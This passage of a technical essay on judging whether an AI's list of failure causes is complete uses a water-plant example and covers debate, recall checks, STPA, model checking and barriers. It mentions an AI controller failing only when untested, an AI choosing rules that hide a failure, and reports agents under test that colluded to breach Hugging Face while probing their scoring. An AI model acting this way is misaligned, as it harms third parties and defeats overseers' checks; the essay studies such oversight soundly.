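| Pump stoppage | A and B | A, B and C |
| Open bypass valve | A and C | A only |
| Faulty sensor | B and C | B only |
| Power cut | Nobody | C only |

In both cases, every pair of enumerators shares exactly one missed failure, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But the merged list is complete in case 1 and lacks the pump stoppage in case 2.

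Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 answered 5.2% of the questions incorrectly. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 questions, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, all the models failed on some of the same questions, even though they came from 21 providers and an overseer would normally consult far fewer enumerators.

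### Rewarding the rival for each omission

The overseer could also reward a rival for every omission it proves in the AI's list. An ordinary AI reviewer tends to propose additions whether or not anything is missing, so the overseer should penalize rejected proposals. If a confirmed omission earns 9 points and a rejected one loses 1, proposing a cause gains points on average only when it has more than a 10% chance of being confirmed. The reward should also depend on how probable the cause is, or the rival could split one pump fault into twenty and collect twenty rewards.

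If A's reward depends on its list surviving these challenges, the result is a form of debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One debater breaks its claim into parts, the opponent attacks the part it considers weakest, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to decide, so the judge does not have to check the whole argument.

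Suppose A claims that its list is complete, and B replies that the list omits private wells. A can answer that its "bypass valve" branch covers them, or that water cannot flow from a well into the mains. Either way, the engineer only has to decide a narrow question about pipes and pressure. This is much easier than working out what the list omits, but it depends on B identifying wells as an omission.

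In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness in this approach, the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which every step looks plausible but one is false, and neither debater can tell which. For example, A might divide the plant's operation into 1,000 conditions and claim that its list covers the failures in each. B predicts untreated water on certain nights, so it has good reason to think A's conclusion is wrong, but it can't locate the false claim. If it challenges one claim at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. The judge can't simply accept that there is a flaw somewhere, because B could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one.

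Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to fix this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. As the estimator, B could give each of A's 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, implying that about one is false without having to identify it. To win, A would have to show that a particular probability is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

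Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. A claim of completeness seems to fail this condition. If the 1,000 claims are independent and each has a 99.9% probability, there is a 37% chance that all are true. If each has a 99.99% probability, the chance is 90%. A claim like "the missing causes add up to less than 0.0010 a year" might be easier to debate, because one tiny omission would hardly affect it.

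### Triggering a failure nobody can explain

A debate still has to end in a question the judge understands. If the missing cause is the valve rhythm, B may be unable to make an argument that an engineer could follow. B could still show that the list omits something by making the failure happen.

B would give the engineers sequences of valve movements that it predicts will let untreated water past the disinfectant pumps. The engineers would isolate part of the plant from the mains, confirm that the pumps, bypass valve, sensor and power supply are working, then run each sequence and test the water that comes out. They should also run random sequences for comparison. If 18 of B's 20 sequences let untreated water through and none of 20 random ones does, A's list lacks a cause, even if no engineer can name it.

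Testing in a simulator is cheaper and safer, but B may have found a fault in the simulator and not in the plant, so the engineers should repeat at least some of the tests on real equipment. A test that triggers the failure doesn't show how likely it is. If the rhythm never arises in ordinary operation, the failure's yearly probability could be close to zero. B could search the plant's records for similar sequences to give the engineers some idea of how often the plant comes close.

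A and B can also find useful tests without naming any cause. The engineers could ask both to predict whether the water will be safe after each of several thousand valve sequences. When the predictions differ, one is wrong, and the engineers can run the sequence to find out which. This avoids the problem of matching entries because A and B only have to agree on what counts as safe water.

Using rival enumerators doesn't prevent shared blind spots. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing the outputs of two such programs might not have revealed any of their failures.

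Even a well-rewarded rival would leave some omissions unproven. B can't deliberately trigger a failure it doesn't know about, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that B will often miss the same failures as A. If both know about a failure, both may withhold it, although a reward for proven omissions gives B a reason not to. B may also know of a failure that engineers can't reproduce, such as one that requires an earthquake or thirty years of corrosion. The hardest case may be a failure in the AI controller that occurs only when the controller detects that nobody is testing it.

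## What do past misses show about a new list?

A plant can fail in ways that a rival enumerator has never thought of and so can't report. Accident records therefore contain some causes that were on nobody's list at the time. In a historical-miss check, an overseer uses these records to test an enumerator. The overseer withholds some known accidents from it, asks it what could go wrong, and counts how many of the accidents it lists.

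An enumerator's recall is the share of failures that it lists. Recall measures how well the enumerator finds failures in general, so it is only indirect evidence about any one list. An AI with excellent recall at other plants could still have left out a branch at this one.

### Running the check

To test the AI at the water plant, the overseer would follow four steps:

1. Choose accidents that the AI doesn't know about. These might be 20 incidents in which untreated water reached the mains at other plants. The overseer should take every incident from some period, or a random sample, because famous accidents may be unusually easy or hard to foresee.
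2. Give the AI only what people knew beforehand. For each incident, this means the drawings, manuals and maintenance log as they stood on some date before the failure.
3. Fix the matching rule before anyone sees the AI's answers. The rule says how closely an entry has to describe an incident to count as listing it.
4. Ask engineers to compare each list with what happened, using that rule, and count the matches.

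The overseer also has to limit the length of the lists or count the entries that engineers reject. Otherwise, an AI could get perfect recall by listing ten thousand causes for each plant.

### What 18 out of 20 would mean

Suppose the AI lists 18 of the 20 incidents, a recall of 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to just under 99%. If the AI's true recall were 68%, it would have a 2.5% chance of listing 18 or more, and if its true recall were at the top of the interval, it would have a 2.5% chance of listing 18 or fewer. With a larger sample, such as 90 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 95%.

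The interval applies only to the population that the 20 incidents came from. At best, that population includes all incidents at similar plants that operators noticed, investigators explained and somebody reported. Siddique points out that companies usually keep their incident databases private because of liability and intellectual property, so the public record may be a poor sample of even those incidents.

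Common causes appear more often in a random sample of incidents, so recall estimates the share of probability that the AI names, not the share of causes. The share of probability is more useful because the overseer can use it to correct the calculated total. If the sample were representative of the water plant, dividing the total by the recall would give 0.0010 / 0.90, or about 0.0011 a year. Even at the low end of the interval, the result would be 0.0010 / 0.68, or about 0.0015, which is within the plant's limit of 0.0020.

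But the true total is 0.0030. The calculation is wrong because people ran the plants in the sample, so none of those plants could have failed through the valve rhythm.

### Leakage and hindsight

An AI has probably read the investigation report for any well-known accident. If someone asks it what could destroy a Space Shuttle, it will mention booster seals and foam, but this may only show that it remembers what happened. Removing names and dates from the documents may not help much, because the AI could still recognise the design.

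A better fix is to use only incidents that happened after the AI's training data ends, and to block its internet access during the test. But there may be very few such incidents, and investigators can take years to explain them. Developers also replace their models quickly, so the plant may be running a different AI by the time an overseer has collected 20 new incidents. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) had to substitute a different Google model because the company retired the one he had planned to test before he ran his experiments.

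Hindsight can also bias the choice of documents. Whoever assembles them knows the outcome, and may include the one memo about a sticking relay while leaving out 500 memos about parts that worked. To avoid this, the overseer could include everything on file at the chosen date, or have someone who doesn't know the outcome choose the documents.

Matching has a similar problem, because after an accident a vague entry can look like a prediction. Suppose well water got into the mains when the pressure dropped. The entry "contamination of the supply" covers this, but it also covers many other failures. A stricter rule would count an entry, such as "backflow from a private connection", only if an engineer who had read it would have known what to inspect. The rule shouldn't require the same wording or the same place in the fault tree, since Siddique notes that five experienced engineers would draw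 five different fault trees of the same system.

If the AI's 18 matches fall to 11 under the stricter rule, its recall is 55%, with an interval from 32% to 77%. The overseer could also ask the engineers to compare each list with incidents that could not have happened at that plant, without telling them which incidents those are. If many of those also seem to match, the entries are too vague for the real matches to mean much.

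### Deleting branches on purpose

In a planted-omission test, which doesn't require any accidents, the overseer deletes some known branches from a fault tree that engineers trust and asks reviewers who haven't seen the original to restore them. Other reviewers get the intact tree, which shows how often they propose additions when nothing has been deleted. AI reviewers have mostly done badly on similar tests with clinical notes and word lists.

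An overseer can test reviewers by removing a branch from a fault tree and checking whether they notice. This doesn't require waiting for accidents, and the removed branch can describe a disaster that has never happened. But the test doesn't show whether the original list was complete. The overseer also has to remove any other clues to the missing branch. If the pump branch is gone but the tree still mentions pump maintenance elsewhere, the omission is too easy to spot.

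The results can also give a rough estimate of the number of real omissions. Suppose the overseer deletes 20 causes and the reviewers restore 12, or 60%. The reviewers also propose three causes that were never in the original tree, and engineers confirm all three. If real omissions are as easy to find as the deleted causes, the reviewers have found about 60% of them. The original tree then had about 3 / 0.6 = 5 real omissions, and about two are still missing.

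Real omissions are probably harder to find, because whoever drew the tree has already overlooked them. If the reviewers found only 20% of the real omissions, there were 15 in total, and 12 are still missing.

The overseer cannot delete the valve rhythm from a tree that never contained it, but could imitate a concept gap by deleting a branch that only specialists would understand, such as one involving an unusual corrosion process. Engineers without that training would then review the tree. This would show how often people notice a gap when they lack the concept, but only for concepts that somebody else has.

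### Nuclear risk assessments and later accidents

The operating record of commercial reactors provides a rough, unplanned historical-miss check on the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study predicted that an American reactor would suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents in which a core melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

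Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study had not included in its estimate. The Chernobyl accident began when operators took wrong actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover.

On this count, the study's recall was one out of three. Core melts from known risks happened about once in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the predicted rate, so the study's error may have come mainly from the failures it left out.

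With only three accidents, the 95% interval for a recall of one out of three runs from 1% to 91%, and the ratio of four could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 12. It is also debatable whether Chernobyl should count against a study of American reactors. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the ratio was nearer ten at first, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. But that figure rests on only two accidents, and the period seems to have been short enough to make them look frequent.

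Even the one hit, Fukushima, depends on the matching rule. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call it an underappreciated risk. Garrick blames the loss of cooling at Unit 1 on a failure to fully understand how the valves' safety logic worked under degraded conditions. Fukushima might also count as a miss if the rule required the list to mention that mechanism.

Because core melts are rare, analysts also study precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, takes the failures in each event, finds where they fit in the accident sequences of its risk models, and calculates how likely core damage was. It counts the event as a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million.

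*The Accident Sequence Precursor program* compared events from 1984 and 1985 with risk assessments. For boiling-water reactors, the main sequences were reasonably consistent with the assessments. For pressurised-water reactors, small coolant leaks did not contribute, although they had in earlier events and the assessments had predicted they would.

Precursors give a much larger sample than accidents do, but this comparison mainly concerns how much each kind of sequence contributes to the risk. It doesn't give the share of precursors whose causes the assessments had left out. Fitting events into a model's existing sequences may also hide omissions, because an analyst can usually find a sequence that fits fairly well.

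### When the failure was on the list

Recall would have been a misleading measure for the Space Shuttle. Engineers already knew about the weaknesses behind both fatal accidents, so a list could have included both weaknesses even if its estimate of the risk was far too low.

Early estimates of the probability of losing a crew on one flight varied widely. Benjamin and colleagues report that in 1982 one company put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, based on engineering judgement. A 1983 analysis that made more use of failure data gave about 1 in 35. Using a model built after both accidents, NASA estimated the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12.

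An overseer running a historical-miss check should therefore record both whether the AI listed each accident and what probability it gave. An accident listed with a probability a hundred times too low counts as a match, but the entry probably wouldn't have changed anyone's decision.

### Multipliers for unknown and underappreciated risk

Benjamin and colleagues propose correcting for both problems with a margin. They compare the risk that analysts had missed or underestimated with the risk that they knew about:

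margin ratio = (total risk − known risk) / known risk

The table gives their suggested ratios and applies each to the water plant's calculated total of 0.0010.

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main evidence | Water plant's yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Several rockets and the Shuttle after 125 flights | 0.0010 |
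| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and no significantly new technology | First 75 flights of the Delta rocket | 0.0020 |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost | First 75 Shuttle flights, assuming later safety improvements | 0.0030 |
| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | First 75 Shuttle flights | 0.0050 |
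| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond past experience, and safety far behind cost or schedule | First 75 flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | Up to 0.0100 |

The plant's true total corresponds to a ratio of 2. An overseer who treated the AI controller as new technology would therefore have calculated a total of at least 0.0030 and seen that the plant might break its limit, without knowing anything about the missing cause. The ratios could also help set the prior for the residual branch.

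These ratios are rough guides, and most of the data comes from spaceflight. Across the first five launches of 15 new rocket systems, 21 of 75 launches failed (28%), compared with about 7% of all launches. Most of these programmes never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from how failure rates fell with experience. The ratios therefore don't measure the recall of any actual list.

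The second row also conflicts with the paper's own analysis. Delta is listed there as evidence for a ratio of about 1, but the analysis found almost no unknown risk in Delta at the start, because engineers had already replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor. That would make the ratio close to 0. The higher figure may be deliberate caution.

Rocket engineers also had many failures to learn from. They fixed each hidden cause once it appeared, so the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights. A water plant that fails once in 333 years can't improve this way, so an overseer would have little reason to shrink the margin just because a few years had passed.

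### What tests of AI hazard analysis measure

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested AI systems on hazard analysis, but their main results mostly concern the quality of what the AI wrote.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models a diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, uses such a diagram to examine what would happen if a flow, pressure or other quantity departed from its intended value. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

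The 19% to 37% is the share of listed scenarios that made sense, not the share of real hazards that the models found. A model that listed only three scenarios, all valid, would score 100%. The similarity score comes closer to recall because it compares the output with an expert's list. However, the gap between the two figures suggests that text can resemble an expert's worksheet without describing the same hazards. That is a good reason not to use software to judge the matches in a historical-miss check. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are also old by now.

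*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 hazard assessments from the car industry. Every assessment concerned the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The researchers told the models about the malfunction and asked them to describe what could happen in a given traffic situation and who could be hurt, then rate the risk. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the models would have thought of the malfunction themselves.

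The models were good at identifying the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but none scored above 0.2 for describing how the malfunction would lead to a dangerous event. They often left out details such as a curve or a slippery road. In one example, the expert's description mentioned a downhill road and the model's did not, although the scenario summary in Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't mention a slope either.

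The models rated hazards poorly too. When they had to write out their reasoning, they wrongly classed 41% of the hazards that needed special safety requirements as needing none, up from 15% when they didn't have to. This can matter for completeness because a hazard on the list can still get no attention if the AI gives it the lowest rating.

Iqbal's study is closer to a test of recall. He gave five older models sensor readings from indoor environments, including 20 cases in which several readings were high but each was below its own limit. Safety standards for chemicals with similar effects on the body add up the readings as fractions of their limits:

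E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Here C is a measured level and L is its limit, and a total E above 1 is a reason for concern. In one of Iqbal's examples, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine dust and organic vapours are each at 80% to 82% of their limits, so E is about 3.2. The models almost always identified a single reading above its limit but rarely warned about combinations like this. Four of the five models scored below 0.03 for identifying that the combined readings called for caution, and the fifth scored 0.21.

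The scores probably exaggerate the weakness. Iqbal says his marking scheme for this question was too strict. In these 20 cases, the models also scored at most 0.29 for comparing each reading with its limit, although he inspected the answers and found that they did this correctly. The best model, DeepSeek, scored 0.59 for recommending suitable actions. An expert might also dispute that the sum applies, because the four substances in the example don't obviously have similar effects.

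Even a reliable score would measure only how often one kind of danger was detected in readings the researcher supplied. It wouldn't show whether a model asked to list failures would think of combinations in which every part seems fine. Such combinations may be easy to leave out of a fault tree because each component would pass its own inspection.

Studies that ask people to rate AI-generated scenarios provide even less evidence about recall. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports whether scenarios were correct and useful. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, two annotators rated 160 scenarios for realism, correct labels and suitable tools. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a scenario passed, but those ratings would not reveal a missing category of risk.

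### An AI incident from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had worked together on the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Published lists of AI risks had already included this failure in broad terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, discusses "reward hacking", in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Under a loose matching rule, the paper might count as having listed the failure ten years in advance.

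Under a strict rule, the entry would have to be specific enough for engineers to know what to check, for instance whether isolated agents could find a way to communicate and then attack a third party. "Reward hacking" is too vague for that. A more detailed list might have met the rule, so the result depends on both the rule and which lists the overseer includes.

The incident could be a fair test for an AI whose training data ends before July 2026, but it would be only one data point. An enumerator that lists the only incident in a sample has a measured recall of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 2.5%.

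### Failures that people never recognised

Every match in a historical-miss check involves a failure that people eventually recognised and explained. An overseer worried about failures beyond human concepts can therefore object that the check samples the wrong failures. An AI could list every explained accident in history and still omit the valve rhythm.

This objection is mostly right, but some failures in the record were beyond the concepts people had at the time. In 1854, John Snow linked a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump, decades before most doctors accepted that germs cause the disease. If an enumerator given only what people knew in 1850 had listed "something invisible in the water that multiplies in the body", that would have shown it could go beyond the concepts of the time.

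Leakage makes it hard to test an AI fairly on past misses. Every current AI was trained on text about germs, so a fair test would need one whose training data stopped before the discovery. Incidents from after a modern AI's training cutoff avoid this problem, but few are likely to need a new concept, and investigators may not yet have developed that concept for those that do.

The overseer can at least score such cases separately. Suppose that 16 of the 20 incidents had familiar causes and four involved a mechanism nobody had described before. The AI might list all 16 familiar ones and two of the new ones. Its overall recall would be 90%, but its recall for new mechanisms would be 50%, with an interval from 7% to 93%. The recall for new mechanisms is more relevant to the valve rhythm, but it is nearly useless because it is based on only four incidents.

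A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. If the AI lists only 8 of 20 failures that people can explain, the overseer has little reason to trust it to list failures that people can't explain.

Some unrecognised failures show up as incidents for which investigators never found a cause. The overseer can't match these to anything on a list, but leaving them out makes the AI's recall look higher. If there were five unexplained incidents besides the 20, and the AI got no credit for them, its recall would fall from 18 out of 20 to 18 out of 25, or 72%.

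Investigators can also identify the wrong cause. If the valve rhythm had let untreated water through at another plant, engineers with no concept of the rhythm might have blamed a faulty sensor. The AI's list includes a faulty sensor, so the incident would count as a match. The overseer can reduce this risk by counting a match only when investigators found physical evidence of the cause, such as the broken sensor.

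## Can a tree be exhaustive without naming every cause?

An overseer can learn from past misses only about causes that somebody eventually explained. A tree can also cover unexplained causes if it divides cases by negation. Every case falls under either "the filter worked" or "the filter did not work", and the second branch includes failures caused by a crack, a flood or something nobody has thought of.

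### Splitting the top event with yes-or-no questions

At the water plant, engineers could start from the untreated water itself and ask whether it passed the dosing point, where the pumps add disinfectant. If it did, they ask whether the pumps were adding the required dose at the time. If it didn't, they ask whether it came through the plant at all. Each question has only two answers, so the four rows of the table cover every way the top event can happen. (If untreated water arrives by two routes, the engineers can count whichever arrived first.)

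| Did the water pass the dosing point? | Second answer | Branches the AI named | Yearly probability named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pumps were adding the required dose | None | – |
| Yes | The pumps were not adding the required dose | Pump failure, faulty sensor, power cut | 0.0007 |
| No | It came through the plant | Open bypass valve | 0.0003 |
| No | It entered the mains outside the plant | None | – |

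(The faulty sensor belongs in the second row if the controller cuts the dose when it gets a false reading.)

The AI's original list didn't show where something might be missing, but this table has two empty rows. Somebody will probably think of private wells for the last one. The first is stranger, because it describes water that passed working pumps and still reached the mains untreated. The valve rhythm, with its 0.0020, belongs there. The engineers don't know that, but they can still check for such a failure by sampling the water downstream while the dose meter reads normal. One bad sample would prove that the list omits something.

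Logically, the four rows cover everything, but that doesn't explain the first row or determine whether its probability is 0.0020 or zero. An engineer who writes zero because nobody can think of a cause repeats the mistake in the original list. The second row could also be missing a cause, even though it already lists three. In effect, the table divides "all other causes" into four smaller residual branches, each with a definite place to look.

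Kaplan suggests a similar starting point. The analyst first describes the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes right. Every failure must depart from the plan at some point, so the analyst can go through the plan step by step and ask what a departure would look like. This works only if the plan is detailed enough. During the valve rhythm, the pumps run and every valve moves within its permitted range, so that night would count as a success under a plan that mentions only pumps and permitted ranges.

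### Rules that generate branches

Kaplan calls finding scenarios "part science and a large part art". Some methods replace part of the art with a rule that generates the branches.

In a HAZOP study, a team combines each quantity in the plant's diagram with guide words such as "no", "less", "more", "reverse" and "other than". For the flow of disinfectant, this gives headings such as "no flow" and "less flow", and the team asks what could cause each one and what would follow. A single measured quantity must be below, at or above its intended value, so these headings also cover every case. But they cover only the quantities that the team lists, one at a time. The valve rhythm keeps each valve within its intended range, so "more" and "less" never apply. "Other than" does apply, but it is just another name for "all other causes". Somebody also has to fill in each heading, and most of the HAZOP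 scenarios that AI models wrote for Lee and colleagues were invalid.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, applies a rule to control actions. It rests on the idea that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed. The analyst lists every controller and every action it can take, then asks how each action could be unsafe in four ways:

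- The controller does not take the action when it is needed.
- It takes the action when that is unsafe.
- It takes the action at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long.

This suits the valve rhythm better than HAZOP does, because one of its headings is "moves a valve at the wrong time or in the wrong order". However, an analyst could write only "opens the bypass valve before the pumps start" under that heading, which would then have an entry but still omit the rhythm.

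*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that enforces the STPA rule in software. A language model first writes the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the structure of controllers and actions. The software then creates one slot for each combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot skip a type. The software also creates a safety constraint slot for each unsafe action and checks that the links from losses through to constraints are intact.

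These checks can show that every listed action has an entry and every listed unsafe action has a constraint. They cannot show that the list of actions is complete, because the model writes that list freely. When Tetteh and colleagues gave several models the same description of a system, GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. With four slots per action, that suggests GPT-4o listed about 12 actions and Claude Sonnet 4 about 62, yet both analyses counted as complete under the tool's rule.

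A slot can also count as filled when nobody has analysed it. In one run, a model returned eight truncated answers, and the tool marked those slots "not applicable". The tool kept a record of doing this, so a careful reader could find the eight slots, but someone checking only for empty slots would miss them.

Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on its own design and searched the results for eight safeguards, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A stronger pair of models produced all eight and a weaker pair produced three. But the weaker pair produced all eight when given a 490-word description of the design and four when given a 66-word description of the same components, so the score partly reflects how much text the models had to work with. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses. The tool's rules require a disclaimer that its analysis is not exhaustive,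 which seems right.

### Proving that a tree is complete for a model

Some engineers prove that a fault tree has no missing causes. They model the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A program called a model checker then explores every sequence of steps that the model allows.

Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn (2005), in *Formal safety analysis of a radio-based railroad crossing using deductive cause-consequence analysis*, give a precise condition. Let Γ be some of the listed failures, and let H be the top event. The set Γ is critical if

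there is a run in which (no listed failure outside Γ has occurred) until H

A set of failures Γ is critical if those failures are enough to make H possible without any other listed failure. A critical set is minimal if no smaller part of it is critical. The analysis is complete when it identifies every minimal critical set. Ortmeier and colleagues prove that engineers can then rule out the top event in the model by preventing one failure from each set.

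Suppose a water treatment plant has two disinfectant pumps, A and B, and a bypass valve, V. In the model, untreated water reaches the mains if both pumps fail or V is left open.

| Failures allowed to occur | Can untreated water reach the mains? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Pump A fails | No |
| Pump B fails | No |
| Valve V is left open | Yes |
| Pumps A and B both fail | Yes |

The minimal critical sets are {V} and {A, B}. The checker can skip the three remaining combinations because they all contain V, which is enough by itself. (Standard fault trees contain no negation, so a further failure never undoes an earlier one, as *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) explains.)

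Suppose an engineer forgets to list the open valve as a failure, but the model still allows the valve to open. The checker will find a run in which untreated water reaches the mains without any listed failure, and it can print that run step by step. The printed run is evidence of the omission that a reviewer would not get from reading the list.

Suppose the engineer leaves the valve out of the model as well. The checker will report that {A, B} is the only minimal critical set, and the proof will be correct. The proof has only relative completeness, meaning that it covers every route to the top event in the model but no interactions that the model omits.

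In the railway crossing that Ortmeier and colleagues studied, a train signals by radio for the barriers to close and brakes if it receives no confirmation. They listed six possible failures, which can combine in 64 ways, but 13 tests were enough to find all six minimal critical sets. Only two of the failures were dangerous by themselves. An earlier fault tree of the same crossing had also passed a proof of completeness, although it treated all six as dangerous by themselves. That proof showed only that the tree left nothing out, so the tree could still overstate the danger of individual failures.

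The six failures were an input to the analysis. Ortmeier and colleagues assume that engineers already have such a list, perhaps from a HAZOP study. Larger models are also harder to analyse. In *Observations on formal safety analysis in practice*, Huhn and Milius (2014) report "numerous and intense complexity problems" with two medium-sized controllers for level crossings, though they eventually classified every relevant combination of faults.

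### Two trucks at a light barrier

A tunnel under the river Elbe in Hamburg shows how a model can both reveal a missing cause and hide one. Three of its tubes were too low for the tallest trucks, but a new fourth tube was high enough, so a control system had to stop the traffic if a tall truck headed for a low tube. *Safety analysis of the height control system for the Elbtunnel* (Ortmeier, Schellhorn and colleagues, 2003) analysed the design with a fault tree and, separately, a model checker.

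The model checker found a cause that the fault tree had left out. If two tall trucks passed the first light barrier side by side, the system would count only one. After the first truck reached the second barrier, the system would operate as if no more were coming. If the other truck then took long enough, it could drive into a low tube without setting off the alarm, even though every component was working as designed.

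The fault tree, in turn, included situations that the model had left out, such as the fourth tube being closed. A second model, written for a different checker, did not show the problem with the two trucks because Ortmeier and colleagues had made a mistake in translating it. The mistake forced every truck to spend a full 30 minutes between the barriers, so two trucks that arrived together also left together. They state that their proofs hold only relative to what the model includes.

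Everyone involved understood trucks and light barriers, so this was an overlooked failure rather than a concept gap. But the checker could find it without the concept of "two trucks side by side", because it had a model in which that could happen and a definition of the top event. The same could be true of the valve rhythm. If the water plant's model described the flow through each valve in enough detail, a checker might print a sequence of movements that lets raw water through, and the engineers could test it without understanding why it works. If the model counted all water as treated whenever the pumps were running, the checker would prove that the rhythm could not let raw water through.

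### Asking for a rule instead of a list

The overseer could ask the AI for both the branches and a rule that generates them. This may work better, since language models tend to judge single items more accurately than they write whole lists. An AI might also be able to say what kind of sequence is worth testing even if it can't explain the valve rhythm.

Suppose the plant has ten valves, and the AI proposes this rule: "Take any two valves, move them in either order, with one of six time gaps between the movements, and test the water." Ten valves form 45 pairs, so the rule generates 45 × 2 × 6 = 540 cases. The engineers can run all of them in a simulator and repeat the suspicious ones on real equipment.

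The engineers can also test the rule itself. If it covers valve timing, it should generate every known valve-timing incident, and if it fails to generate even one, it is too narrow. The rule's limits are also visible, so an engineer who has never heard of the rhythm can still ask why it stops at two valves. A list of four causes helps much less here, because it doesn't show what the AI considered before stopping.

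Wider rules quickly become impractical. A rule that takes five valves in any order, with one of six gaps between each movement and the next, generates about 39 million cases. The engineers would have to test a sample or ask the AI which cases to try first. Kaplan describes a Russian method that might help with the second option. It replaces "What can go wrong?" with "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?"

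A rule can also be too broad to use. "Any sequence that lets untreated water through" covers the valve rhythm but doesn't identify any particular sequence to test. An AI that wanted to hide the rhythm could also choose a rule that excludes it, so the overseer should ask for the reason behind each of the rule's limits.

### Barriers that work whatever the cause

An overseer may not need to complete the tree if something stops the consequence. Suppose the water plant holds its water in a tank and opens the outlet only after a test shows the water is safe. This barrier would work equally well against a pump failure and a cause nobody can describe, because it doesn't depend on why the water is untreated.

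If the barrier fails 1% of the time it is needed, it reduces the true total from 0.0030 a year to 0.00003, far below the limit of 0.0020. But this calculation assumes the barrier works as well against the unlisted cause as against the named ones. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

| Barrier fails against named causes | Barrier fails against the valve rhythm | Yearly probability of untreated water in the mains |
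|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.00101 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.00201 |

In the last row, the barrier does nothing against the rhythm, and the plant just breaks its limit.

The railway crossing has a safeguard of this kind. The train brakes unless it receives confirmation that the crossing is secure, so it brakes whether the motor has jammed or the radio has failed. The critical sets list the failures that defeat this safeguard. If the barriers stick open and a faulty sensor reports them closed, the train receives confirmation and drives on. A false signal that the train has already passed is enough by itself, because it can reopen the barriers after the train has received confirmation.

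The Hamburg tunnel's emergency stop was less independent of the cause than it looked. A detector near the low tubes could still have picked up the second truck, but the system ignored that detector whenever it registered no tall trucks nearby. This rule was meant to prevent false alarms, which the previous system had produced about 700 times a year.

A barrier can therefore catch a failure beyond human concepts, but only if people can recognise and test for the failure's result. The harmful water also has to pass through the barrier, so a tank at the plant would not stop harmful water from a private well further along the pipes. The test has to respond to the danger itself, since a chlorine meter could give a normal reading for water that is still unsafe. It also has to finish before anyone drinks the water. Finally, the cause must not disable the barrier, which is a good reason to deny the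 AI controller access to the outlet valve and the test.

### Detecting an unusual mechanism inside the AI

The overseer could also use mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that the AI produces through a different internal process from the one it uses in trusted cases. This doesn't require explaining either process. In the example of the diamond and the camera, a detector might pick up that the AI predicts a picture of a diamond because of the tampering and not because the diamond is there.

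An early method, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), measured how far a new case lies from the trusted ones:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a set of numbers that summarises the model's internal state, μ is its average over the trusted cases, and Σ describes how those numbers normally vary. A large d means the model's internal state is unusual.

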